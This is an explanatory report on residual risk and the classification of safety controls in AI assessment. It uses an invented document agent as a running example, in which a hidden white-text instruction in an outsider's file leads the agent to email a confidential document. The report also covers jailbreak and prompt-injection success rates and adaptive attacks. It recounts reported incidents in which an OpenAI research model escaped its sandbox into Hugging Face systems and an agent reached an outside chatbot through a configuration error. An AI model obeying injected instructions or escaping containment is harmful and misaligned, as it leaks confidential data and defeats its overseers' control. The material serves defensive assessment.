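# Residual risk and types of control in AI safety assessment: preventing, detecting, recording, responding and governing

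## What residual risk is, and the example used throughout

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has put its safeguards in place. The idea is standard in safety engineering and information security. The operator of a nuclear plant can make a radiological spill very unlikely but cannot rule one out, so the operator needs to know how much risk is left and decide whether to accept it. An AI safety assessor likewise finds out what could go wrong with a system built on an AI model, examines the safeguards, and states what risk remains.

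The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives three definitions of residual risk in its glossary. Two describe the portion of risk left after an organisation applies its security measures, and the third describes what is left after it documents and performs its responses. An assessor needs a stricter definition, because a firm can apply and document a safeguard that does very little. For an assessment, residual risk is the risk that remains after the assessor credits each control with only as much effect as the evidence supports.

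### A document agent that can send email

The example in this report is an invented firm whose staff use a document agent. The agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, connected to software tools. It opens files that outsiders send in, such as tenders, contracts and CVs. It summarises them and looks up related papers in the firm's document store, which includes some confidential material. It can also email documents to people inside and outside the firm.

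Now an outsider sends a file containing a line of white text on a white background, which says to find a certain confidential document and mail it to an address the outsider controls. The agent opens the file, the model treats the line as an instruction, and the agent mails the document to that address.

Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why it is hard to stop. The article compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone smuggles commands into a database through a web form. Programmers could prevent that attack because database software can keep commands separate from data. An LLM does not separate them, since it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text in front of it, whoever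 wrote that text. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, that risk owners should treat it as a residual risk, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of an LLM.

### Threat, harm and the simple formula

In its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), NIST defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could do damage through an information system. Here the threat is the hostile file, and the harm is a stranger obtaining a confidential document. Severity is the size of that harm, which is small for an old price list and large for the terms of a merger. Likelihood is the chance that the harm occurs within a stated period. NIST estimates it by combining the chance that someone launches the attack with the chance that the attack then does damage.

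Safety engineers use slightly different terms. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that cybersecurity specialists use "threat modelling" for threats to a system, while people who study frontier AI sometimes use it for threats the system poses to society. The document agent example involves a threat to the system, although the people named in a leaked document may suffer more than the firm.

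A control is any technical or organisational measure meant to change the likelihood, size or handling of a harm. Inherent risk is the risk before the assessor counts any controls. It is partly hypothetical because hardly anyone runs an agent with every safeguard removed, and the assessor has to state which controls the baseline excludes. If the developer trained the model to ignore instructions inside files, for example, that training is a control. An assessor who measures inherent risk on the trained model and then subtracts the training's effect as a safeguard has counted it twice.

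The usual way to combine these quantities is multiplication:

risk = likelihood × severity

If a payment error would cost 200,000 dollars and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in a year, the expected loss is 2,000 dollars a year. Controls then scale the figure down. In *Belief at Risk* (2026), a paper on measuring the risk of AI agents, the relation is

residual risk = (1 − κ) × inherent risk

where κ (kappa) is the effectiveness of the controls, from 0 for no meaningful control upwards. With κ at 0.8, a fifth of the risk remains. The formula is most sensitive where firms make their boldest claims. The difference between 95% and 99% effectiveness looks slight, yet the first leaves five times as much risk as the second.

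### When nobody knows the likelihood

An assessor can often estimate the likelihood of accidents and equipment failures from past records. Under NIST's guide, the likelihood of an attack depends on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets, which the assessor has to judge. If the chance of the payment error is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the expected loss is between 200 and 20,000 dollars a year. Reporting the full range shows how uncertain the estimate is, which a midpoint would hide.

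Many organisations use rating scales instead. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, recommend five-point scales for impact and likelihood. For an invented research agent that reads the web, they rate prompt injection through malicious websites at 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, because real cases exist and an attacker needs no access to the system. Such ratings help to rank risks, but a score of 20 (impact multiplied by likelihood) does not mean twice the risk of a score of 10, because nobody has established that the steps on either scale are equal.

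More elaborate mathematics does not remove the difficulty. In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) derive the strength of controls from a model of how a failure spreads. Their measure, K, is the probability of catastrophe without the controls divided by the probability with them. For a simulated warehouse robot, K is 1.527 and the probability of catastrophe with controls is 0.506, which implies a probability of about 0.77 without them. The controls therefore remove roughly a third of the probability, which is useful to know if the model's inputs are sound. The same robot's residual-risk score is 2,563,283. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues caution that the scores are only for comparison and do not correspond to money or physical loss, but a reader who saw only the seven-digit number could easily think otherwise. Ziosi and colleagues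 warn of this false precision, particularly where people use scores to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources.

Multiplying probability by severity also fails when severity is extreme. As Feakins and colleagues observe, if a deployment had even a negligible chance of causing existential catastrophe, its severity would appear to be infinite. Any probability above zero would then give an infinite risk, so a careful deployment and a reckless one would get the same result. British safety regulation uses a different test, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the risk owner keeps reducing the risk until the expense and effort of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

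AI systems add to this in ways that ordinary office software does not. Their behaviour is learned, so an engineer cannot read the code and confirm that the model will never obey an instruction in a file. Tests give evidence only about the cases tried and others like them. Attackers also adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, first with fixed attacks and then with attacks that were automatically revised in response to the results. The highest attack success rate, averaged across the defences, rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. Some defences let through few of the fixed attacks but as many as half of the adaptive ones. The system also changes when a supplier updates the model or the firm connects another tool. Khoo and colleagues note that combining two capabilities can create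 new risks. This applies to the document agent, since reading outsiders' files and sending email are each fairly harmless alone. NIST's guide describes the usefulness of any risk assessment as "bounded in time", and for an agent whose model changes every few months, that time can be short.

### Tolerance and acceptance

How much risk remains is a factual question, even when the answer is uncertain, but people must choose how much is acceptable. Risk tolerance is the level beyond which an organisation treats a risk as unacceptable. Feakins and colleagues assign the choice of that level to the people with a stake in the system, including regulators, users and developers. Risk acceptance is a further step, in which a named person, the risk owner, decides whether to run the system with the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

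Tolerance and acceptance do not always coincide. The document agent's residual risk might be within the firm's tolerance even though nobody has accepted it, because nobody has told the head of operations that it exists. Or the head of operations might knowingly accept a risk above the limit for three months while engineers build a better safeguard. The decision does not change the chance of a leak in either case. An assessment that lists a risk as "accepted" records who answers for it but gives no evidence about its size.

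Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, obliges providers of high-risk systems to reduce residual risk, for each hazard and for the system overall, until it is "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes this judgment. It requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, which makes it harder to change the limit after seeing the results. Thresholds also determine which risks get attention. In Khoo and colleagues' research-agent example, 38 risks applied to the system, but only 10 remained for treatment after the imaginary company applied its cut-offs.

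If an estimate of residual risk is rough, the true risk may be over the limit even when the estimate is just under it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI therefore calls for a safety margin to account for changes after the assessment, tests that failed to reveal what a model can do, and safeguards that someone circumvents or switches off. Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier developers often omit such margins. They also find no settled method for combining separate risks into an overall judgement, or for deciding whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable.

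### The auditor's formula

Financial auditors have a well-known formula that resembles the ones above and measures something else:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards for US public companies, defines the terms in *AS 1101*. Inherent risk is how susceptible an item in the accounts is to a material misstatement (an error or fraud large enough to matter), before the auditor considers any controls. Control risk is the risk that the company's controls will not prevent the misstatement or detect it in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures will miss it. Audit risk is the product of these three risks, and is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on materially misstated accounts.

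Auditors can plan their tests by working backwards from the audit risk they will accept. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on sampling, splits detection risk into two parts, one for broad analytical checks and one for detailed tests of individual items. Suppose the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%, sets inherent risk at the maximum of 100%, and expects the company's controls to miss half of all material misstatements and the analytical checks to miss 30% of what gets past the controls. The detailed tests may then miss at most 0.05 ÷ (1.0 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 33%, of the misstatements that remain. The PCAOB cautions that the model is a planning aid and leaves out factors that matter.

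The multiplication works because each miss rate in that chain applies only to the misstatements that the earlier checks missed. An assessor who multiplies the average miss rates of two AI safeguards will underestimate how often both fail if the same hostile files tend to defeat both.

Some texts call audit risk "residual risk", but the two are different. Audit risk is the chance that the auditor is wrong. It does not account for how much damage follows, beyond the threshold of materiality, and the auditor can lower it by testing more even if the company's controls stay just as weak. For the document agent, the equivalent is the chance that the assessor declares the agent adequately protected when it is not. More testing reduces that chance, but the agent becomes safer only if somebody fixes what the tests find.

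In the auditor's model, the risk of material misstatement, which is the product of the first two factors, is closest to residual risk. The Tennessee Society of CPAs confirms in *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement* that the US standard SAS 145 keeps this product. The term "detection risk" can mislead here, because it concerns only the auditor's procedures. A monitor that the firm runs on its agent's outgoing mail belongs under control risk because it is one of the firm's own controls.

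### Three questions for every control

Before giving a control any credit for reducing inherent risk, the assessor has to determine whether it exists, whether it is operating, and whether it works against the threat being assessed. These checks follow NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, in which assessors determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome".

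Suppose the firm limits its agent's email to a list of approved domains. The assessor can establish that the list exists by reading the configuration. Establishing that the control operates means examining the live system, where the check has to run on every message, with no forgotten exceptions. Whether it works depends on the attacker. If the list includes a public webmail provider because some clients use it, an outsider can open an account there and receive the document even though the control is operating as configured. A control can also work well but be irrelevant to a particular failure. In the model that Karim and colleagues built, a control gets no credit on a failure path that does not pass through it.

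Auditing has a sensible default for untested controls, which is to assume that control risk is at its maximum. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor must test a control before relying on it to set control risk any lower. The PCAOB's sampling standard also shows what such a test can establish. An auditor who can tolerate a 5% rate of lapses might check 60 items and find none. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no lapses less than 5% of the time (0.95 to the power of 60 is about 0.046), so the auditor may reasonably conclude that the rate is lower. But this answers only the second question. Checking that 60 ordinary emails passed through the domain check correctly does not show what happens when a hostile file supplies the address.

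The controls available for such an agent are mostly familiar ones. In *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), a scheme for listing an agent's components and risks, external communication calls for approval before sending and a list of allowed domains, while high autonomy combined with powerful tools calls for tamper-resistant logs and an emergency stop, among other measures. The invented firm has one control of each of five kinds:

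- Preventive: the mail tool blocks any message to a domain outside the approved list.
- Detective: a monitor scans outgoing mail and alerts the security team when an attachment matches a confidential document.
- Evidentiary: a log that the agent cannot alter records each file it opens, each tool it calls and each message it sends.
- Responsive: the engineer on call can cut off the agent's access to email and ask the recipient's mail provider to remove the message.
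- Governance: the head of operations owns the risk, sets the limit for it, and decides in writing whether to accept what remains.

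## Sorting controls by what they do

The document agent example includes one control of each of the five kinds, but real safeguards are harder to classify. A firm might list "logging", "human oversight" and "isolation", each of which covers measures that do quite different jobs. The assessor needs to know which job a measure does before testing it, because an attack that tests whether a filter blocks an email won't show whether a log is complete.

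A preventive control stops a harmful event or limits in advance how far it can reach. Restricted permissions limit reach, as do sandboxes, which are computing environments that keep a program away from everything outside them. An agent that can open only one client's folder may still leak that client's papers, but no one else's. A detective control reveals that a harmful event is happening or has happened. An evidentiary control keeps records from which someone else, such as a regulator or a client's lawyer, can later establish what happened, who authorised it and whether a claim was true, without having to take the firm's word. A responsive control stops, limits, reverses or repairs harm once somebody knows of the event. A governance control assigns ownership, sets thresholds, determines who may accept risk and checks that the other controls operate.

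A control's assurance type is the function it serves, and so the kind of assurance it can give. The five types are a working classification, not a published standard. Auditors and security engineers will recognize most of them, but the separate class for evidence is unusual.

### A sorting procedure

Before sorting the controls, the assessor has to decide which event counts as the harm. For the document agent, it is a confidential document arriving in an outsider's mailbox. An assessor could instead choose an earlier step, such as the model following the hidden line, but the block on unapproved domains would then come after the event and look like a response. Either choice can work, but switching partway through lets the assessor count the same control twice.

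With the event fixed, the assessor asks three questions about each control:

- When does it act, relative to the event?
- What does it change?
- What would the firm lose without it?

Most preventive controls act before the event, and most responsive controls act after somebody has noticed it, so timing is enough to identify them. Detective and evidentiary controls can both run during the event and afterwards, so timing does not separate them. They differ in that a detective control changes what the firm knows, while an evidentiary control changes what somebody can prove. Governance controls have no fixed place in the sequence because they act on the other controls.

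The question of what would be lost without a control is often the quickest to answer. Without the block on unapproved domains, more documents would leave the firm. Without the monitor, the same documents would leave, but the security team might not find out until a client told them weeks later. Without the log, the alert would still go off, but nobody could tell which file carried the instruction or whether the agent had sent other documents earlier. Without the engineer's cut-off, the agent would keep sending documents after the alert. If nobody owned the risk, nothing would change that afternoon, but colleagues might keep adding exceptions to the approved list over the following year.

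Redundant controls can mislead an assessor who imagines removing only one at a time. If the firm's mail server also blocked unapproved domains, removing either that block or the one in the mail tool would appear to make no difference. The assessor therefore has to imagine removing the duplicates as well.

Some controls cause two kinds of loss when they disappear. These get two entries, and each entry needs its own evidence.

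### Cases that are hard to place

The firm's log serves only as evidence if nobody reads it until a complaint arrives. If a program checked the entries every minute and raised an alarm when the agent opened an unusual number of files, the program would be a detective control that depended on the log, and the log would still serve as evidence. A log can also deter an employee who knows that the system records every download, but an outsider using a throwaway address has little reason to care. Before counting the log as a preventive control, an assessor would need evidence that it changes the behaviour of the people who pose the threat.

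Human approval usually both prevents and records. If an employee had to confirm every attachment before it left the firm, the confirmation would be preventive because it could stop the attachment from being sent. It would also record who authorised the message. Either function can fail while the other works. An employee who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day without reading still creates a full record but prevents very little. If a careful colleague gives permission aloud instead, they may stop a leak but leave no record.

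Isolation can be a preventive control or a response, depending on when it starts. Putting the agent in a sandbox before it opens any file is preventive, and it can limit an attack that nobody notices. Cutting the agent off after an alarm is a response, even if the engineer changes the same network settings. The timing affects residual risk because the response can help only when the alarm goes off. If the alarm misses half of all incidents, isolation that depends on it can help in at most the other half.

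The firm's mail monitor could also change type without any change to its software. At present it only raises an alert. If the firm delayed each message until it had been scanned and held back any match, the scan would become preventive and the alert would remain detective. Backups are also hard to classify, because a firm makes them before anything goes wrong. They are responsive because they let the firm restore its files afterwards, but they don't help if a stranger has already read a document.

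### How other schemes divide controls

Auditors commonly sort controls into three classes: preventive, detective and corrective. Corrective controls fix an error that someone has found, and often its cause as well. The scheme has no class for keeping evidence, probably because bookkeeping already produces records before anyone thinks about controls. An AI agent, however, can open 300 files and send 40 emails without leaving a usable account of why, unless someone has built a way to keep one.

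NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, published in 2024, has six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Govern, Protect and Detect correspond roughly to governance, preventive and detective controls, and responsive controls cover both Respond and Recover. Identify means knowing what systems and risks an organisation has, which in an assessment is largely the assessor's own job. The framework splits record-keeping across three functions, with log generation under Protect, monitoring under Detect and the preservation of incident records under Respond. This split suits a manager running a security programme, but makes it hard to see whether the records as a whole could settle a dispute.

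*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) uses four different categories. A governance objective is a goal, such as accountability. A technical control is a mechanism that puts part of the goal into practice, such as limited credentials or logging. A runtime guardrail is a technical control that intervenes while the agent is working, by allowing, denying, delaying, escalating or changing an action. Assurance evidence is the material that shows which controls exist, whether they ran and what effect they had.

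Koch's main concern is where to put each control. In the worked example, a company's purchasing agent may send orders only to approved vendors. That rule suits a runtime guardrail because software can check the vendor before the order goes out. The agent must also rank suppliers fairly, but no precise rule captures fairness, so Koch assigns that requirement to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review instead of a guardrail.

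For every control, Koch also has the designer write down the actor, the action, the resource affected, the condition, the decision, the resulting evidence and the accountable party. For the document agent, the rule would be that the agent may email an outside address only if its domain is on the list. The mail tool allows or denies the message, the log records the decision, and the head of operations owns the rule. This apparently single control involves a preventive, an evidentiary and a governance control, any of which could fail while the others held.

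The broadest scheme of the group comes from Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*. They extracted 831 measures from 13 frameworks by governments, standards bodies and research organisations, and tried several ways of arranging them, including by stage of risk management and by who carries them out. A combination of the AI system's life cycle and the split between technical and social measures accommodated the most. The result has four categories and 23 subcategories:

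| Category | Measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% |
| Unclassified | 16 | 2% |

This taxonomy is a good checklist for finding measures that a firm has forgotten, but it is less helpful for judging what a measure does in an incident. One subcategory, content safety controls, covers systems that "detect, filter, and label" AI-generated content, so it can include both tools that block content and tools that only label it. Saeri and colleagues say that their taxonomy does not evaluate effectiveness.

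### What researchers have proposed and tested

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) counts safeguards for AI agents by function. The review screened 186 sources on malicious attacks against agents, with a cut-off of July 2026, and kept 98, including research papers, security advisories and incident reports. It extracted 284 distinct attacks and 452 distinct safeguards, and sorted the safeguards into five control types that differ somewhat from the five functions above.

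| Control type in the review | Examples | Safeguards | Share | Nearest function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Lists of permitted tools, input validation | 247 | 54.6% | Preventive |
| Detective | Prompt-injection detectors, inspection of tool calls | 141 | 31.2% | Detective |
| Containment | Sandboxes, limited credentials, human approval | 48 | 10.6% | Preventive |
| Corrective | Cleaning an agent's memory, undoing a software update | 14 | 3.1% | Responsive |
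| Recovery | Revoking access, notifying those affected, audit trails | 2 | 0.4% | Responsive or evidentiary |

The review separates containment from prevention because containment limits the damage from attacks that have got through. But engineers set up the containment measures it lists in advance, so those measures count as preventive in the five-function list. Prevention and containment together account for 295 safeguards, about 65% of the total. Only 16, fewer than 4%, are corrective or recovery measures, and the review has no separate class for governance.

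Truong-Le and colleagues then recorded 660 links between a safeguard and an attack, each stated explicitly in a source. Researchers had tested the safeguard against the attack in 278 of these, or 42.1%. The review rated coverage as strong if the safeguard addressed the core of the attack and left it little chance of success under the conditions tested. Only 32 links earned that rating, which is 11.5% of those tested and just under 5% of all 660. Another 107 were rated partial and 139 limited. The remaining 382 were untested and have no rating, so an assessor cannot count them as either failures or effective protection.

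A control's rating needs to be listed with the control's function. In one attack, an adversary hides instructions in the description of a tool that the agent may choose to use. The source for this case tested a filter and proposed a method by which the agent corrects itself. The review rated the filter as limited and the self-correction as partial. The self-correction may reduce the consequences after the agent has acted, so an assessor would be wrong to read "partial" as "stops some of these attacks".

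The percentages describe published work and don't measure what firms have installed or how often attacks occur. Several safeguards may come from one source, and researchers probably find it easier to publish a new filter than an account of cleaning up after a leak. The percentages also depend heavily on the choice of literature. Governance measures make up 30% of the collection that Saeri and colleagues took from policy frameworks, while this collection has no governance category.

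The sorting was also uncertain. Two people coded the safeguards independently, and an adjudication process then settled their differences. On the 165 safeguards that could be compared, they chose the same control type 69% of the time. The kappa statistic, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement (and is unrelated to the κ for control effectiveness), was 0.41. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 48% agreement. The coders also recorded very different numbers of safeguards, 412 and 218, so they disagreed about what counted as a separate safeguard. The data don't support much more precision than "roughly half preventive and a third detective".

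Audit logs are one reason controls are hard to sort. *Agents of Chaos* places logging and audit trails under recovery in its method section, but lists audit logging among the detective safeguards in its results. Both placements make sense, because investigators use logs to spot attacks and to reconstruct them. But a reader cannot tell from the totals how many of the 452 safeguards preserve evidence. With a separate evidentiary class, a coder would have to decide whether each log supports detection, preserves evidence or does both.

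### Sorting OpenAI's published safeguards

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, groups the company's safeguards under model alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. It followed an incident in July, when a research model escaped the company's isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

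*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives a more detailed description. If we take the harmful event to be a model reaching systems it should not, or helping a user do serious harm, the main safeguards sort as follows.

| Safeguard | Function | What OpenAI would lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training without internet access, inside sandboxes and network barriers | Preventive | The barrier around the model |
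| Alignment training | Preventive | A lower chance that the model attempts harm |
| Classifiers that block help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Preventive | The block on dangerous requests |
| Auto-Review, which refers risky coding actions back to the employee | Preventive | A check before the action |
| Monitoring of all activity by frontier research models | Detective | Early knowledge of an escape |
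| Automatic pause when a model reaches the internet | Responsive | An immediate limit on the damage |
| Control Room, a central system for halting research models | Responsive | A fast stop that works across projects |
| Searches for misuse across user accounts after release | Detective | Knowledge of abuse that no single conversation reveals |
| Escape attempts by OpenAI's own models, and outside testing | Governance | A check on whether the barriers work |
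| Safety reviews between stages, and oversight by a board committee | Governance | A decision on whether to proceed |

Classifiers are preventive controls because more dangerous requests would succeed without them, even though they have to detect a request to block it. The escape attempts belong under governance because they test other controls and stop nothing themselves.

An assessor should separate monitoring from response, although 日本時事新聞 describes them as a single layer of defence. An incident on 20 September shows why. An agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company stopped the work only after two and a half hours. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene,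 and also stops it if Control Room goes down. The 35 seconds exclude the time people spend noticing a problem and deciding what to do.

The table has no evidentiary row because neither news report describes a safeguard meant to preserve records for outsiders, although searching for misuse across user accounts requires records. System cards, the documents in which OpenAI publishes test results, come closest, but they are the company's own summaries. An assessor would ask for the underlying test records and find out who could alter them. OpenAI may have a safeguard that the published descriptions omit, and sorting the controls is an easy way to see that an assessor needs to ask.

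### Whether the labels matter

Someone who has to secure a real system might reasonably regard sorting controls this way as paperwork. Calling a log "evidentiary" does not improve it, and the coders' disagreements show that careful people will label the same safeguard differently.

The labels matter when the assessor decides how much each control reduces risk. If an assessor entered the document agent's log in the residual-risk formula with an effectiveness of 0.5, the firm's calculated risk of a leak would halve, but just as many documents would go out. It would also be a mistake to count all five controls as layers of defence against the hostile file, because only the block on unapproved domains can stop the agent from emailing the outsider. The monitor and the engineer's cut-off may reduce the damage if people act quickly enough. The log and the head of operations' signature do not affect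 whether the first email leaves.

Governance controls are as easy to over-credit as records. Koch points out that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its deployed agent still lacks meaningful runtime controls. A monthly committee can improve the block on unapproved domains by ordering tests and closing exceptions. That improvement should show up when someone tests the block, so crediting the committee as well would count it twice.

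Sorting controls by function does not rank them by quality. A preventive filter that attackers can easily evade may leave more risk than a good monitor backed by a fast response. The log is also useful even though it blocks nothing, because after a leak the firm needs it to work out which documents went out and which clients to warn.

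## Testing preventive controls and measuring what gets through

Some preventive controls block an action, and others only make it less likely. The document agent's mail tool refuses any message to a domain outside the approved list, whatever the model produces, so the agent cannot mail such an address while certain assumptions hold. The supplier has also trained the model to ignore instructions inside files, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, noting that defences inside the model make unsafe behaviour less likely but give no boundary that holds independently of the model. A filter that uses a second model to judge whether a file looks hostile also only reduces the likelihood of harm, even if ordinary code enforces the judgement, because the judgement may be wrong.

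The firm counts the supplier's training as part of its baseline, not as one of its own five controls. The assessor still needs to know how often the training fails, because that determines how often the block is needed.

### Testing a hard limit

To test a hard limit, an assessor lists the conditions it depends on and tries to make each one false. The domain block works only if every message goes through the mail tool and the agent has no other way to send data out, such as an upload tool or a shared link. It also requires that only an administrator can edit the list and that the firm trusts everyone who can open a mailbox at a listed domain. The assessor should call the mail tool directly with forbidden addresses, including in the copy fields, instead of waiting for a hostile file to make the model do so, because a single message that gets through shows that the block can be bypassed, however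 many others it has stopped.

Li and colleagues built a system that automatically writes protective software around a model, and some of its early designs failed because they relied on false assumptions. One design guarded customers' personal data by checking calls to two named tools, so any other tool with the same abilities would have bypassed the check. It scored 95 on the tasks that guided its development, ten points above an alternative design, but scored nine points below the alternative on new tasks. Another design capped the number of changes an agent could make, but counted each change only after it happened. When the agent made several calls at once, they all passed the check before the count increased.

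Some assumptions go unlisted because nobody thinks of them. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face in July 2026 broke out of their isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, recommend attacking the whole system, because tests confined to the model miss weaknesses in databases, input filters and other components. In one of their operations at Microsoft, the testers used hand-written prompts and a chain of several techniques to extract private user data.

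### Reading an attack success rate

For training and filters, the usual evidence is an attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that tests AI models, gives the chance that an attacker breaks a model's safeguards within one attempt. The attacks seek help with chemical or biological weapons, in single messages and in longer conversations, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. Its newest reports include three models from November 2026:

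| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These are rates for jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its own safety rules. They do not measure how often a document agent would follow a hidden instruction in a tender. Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people attack anonymised models for prizes. In the contest of 16 to 27 November, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

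Before using any such rate, an assessor needs to know who attacked, how much effort they made, which version they attacked and whether they adapted to the defence. An earlier Gray Swan contest tested indirect prompt injection, which is closer to the document agent's problem. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants could read the agent's conversation before writing an attack, knew which action to trigger and could try again after seeing the response. A real outsider would usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn.

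In another respect, the rates are too low for the firm's purposes. In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also hid it from the user. If the document agent sent out the terms of a merger and then told the employee what it had done, the attack would count as a failure under those rules.

The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. The participants submitted only 67,634 of their attempts for a verdict, presumably the promising ones, and 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those submitted. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest, so it probably ended before the attackers ran out of ideas. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, measures effort instead, by estimating what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each of four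 leading models reliably.

Other details of a test can change which model looks safest or how often an attack appears to succeed. In *proprietary problems*, a report from the security vendor Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models with single prompts and with longer conversations, and the two methods ranked the models differently. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reported that repeating unchanged requests had an apparent success rate of 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% when another model evaluated the answers and 42% in an informal manual review.

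Attackers who adapt usually do better than a fixed list of attacks, as the tests on Qwen3-4B showed. Dziemian and colleagues cite adaptive attacks that got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

The version tested matters because suppliers change safeguards right up to release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, with its external classifiers switched off, that rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every one. Variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only those would have missed the weakness in the underlying model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 presents the reverse problem. It reports agent tests run without the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, so the product may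 let less through than those results suggest.

### From one attempt to many

An outsider who fails once can send another file. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that they all fail. Suppose that the document agent's model obeys a hidden instruction in 1.4% of attempts, a figure borrowed from the table above purely for the arithmetic. The chance of at least one success is about 13% after 10 attempts and about 76% after 100. Halving p to 0.7% lowers the second figure only to about 50%.

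Real attempts are seldom independent, and the error can go in either direction. The formula overestimates the probability of success when some requests are much easier than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore gives each harmful request its own probability of success, and uses a small number of attempts per request to estimate how those probabilities vary. Suppose half of all requests never succeed and the other half succeed 2.8% of the time. The average is still 1.4%, but the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 47% for a request picked at random and 94% for one in the vulnerable half.

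Li and colleagues found an even larger gap when they let an attacking model revise its attacks up to 16 times per task. The share of tasks on which it succeeded at least once rose from 10.7% to 17.9%, whereas 16 independent attempts, each with a 10.7% chance of success, would have succeeded on about 84%. The result is encouraging, but it rests on little data (the percentages would fit 28 tasks, with successes rising from three to five), and a more skilful attacker might have done better.

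The formula gives too low an answer when attackers learn, because p then rises from one attempt to the next. Attackers can also learn from each other. Dziemian and colleagues identified attack strategies that transferred across 21 of their 41 scenarios and several families of models. Once someone publishes such a strategy, a newcomer may be as likely to succeed on the first attempt as an expert is after many.

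### What a clean test can establish

Suppose the assessor sends 300 hostile files through the complete agent, and no confidential document reaches an outsider. As with the auditor's sample of 60 items, this result only puts an upper limit on the leak rate. Since 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 5%, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same limit, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a leak. At a leak rate of 1%, 100 independent attempts would still have a 63% chance of causing at least one leak.

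The same 300 files barely test the domain block. If the model follows 1.4% of hidden instructions, only about four of the files would produce a message for the block to stop. The assessor can test the block hundreds of times in an afternoon by calling the mail tool directly.

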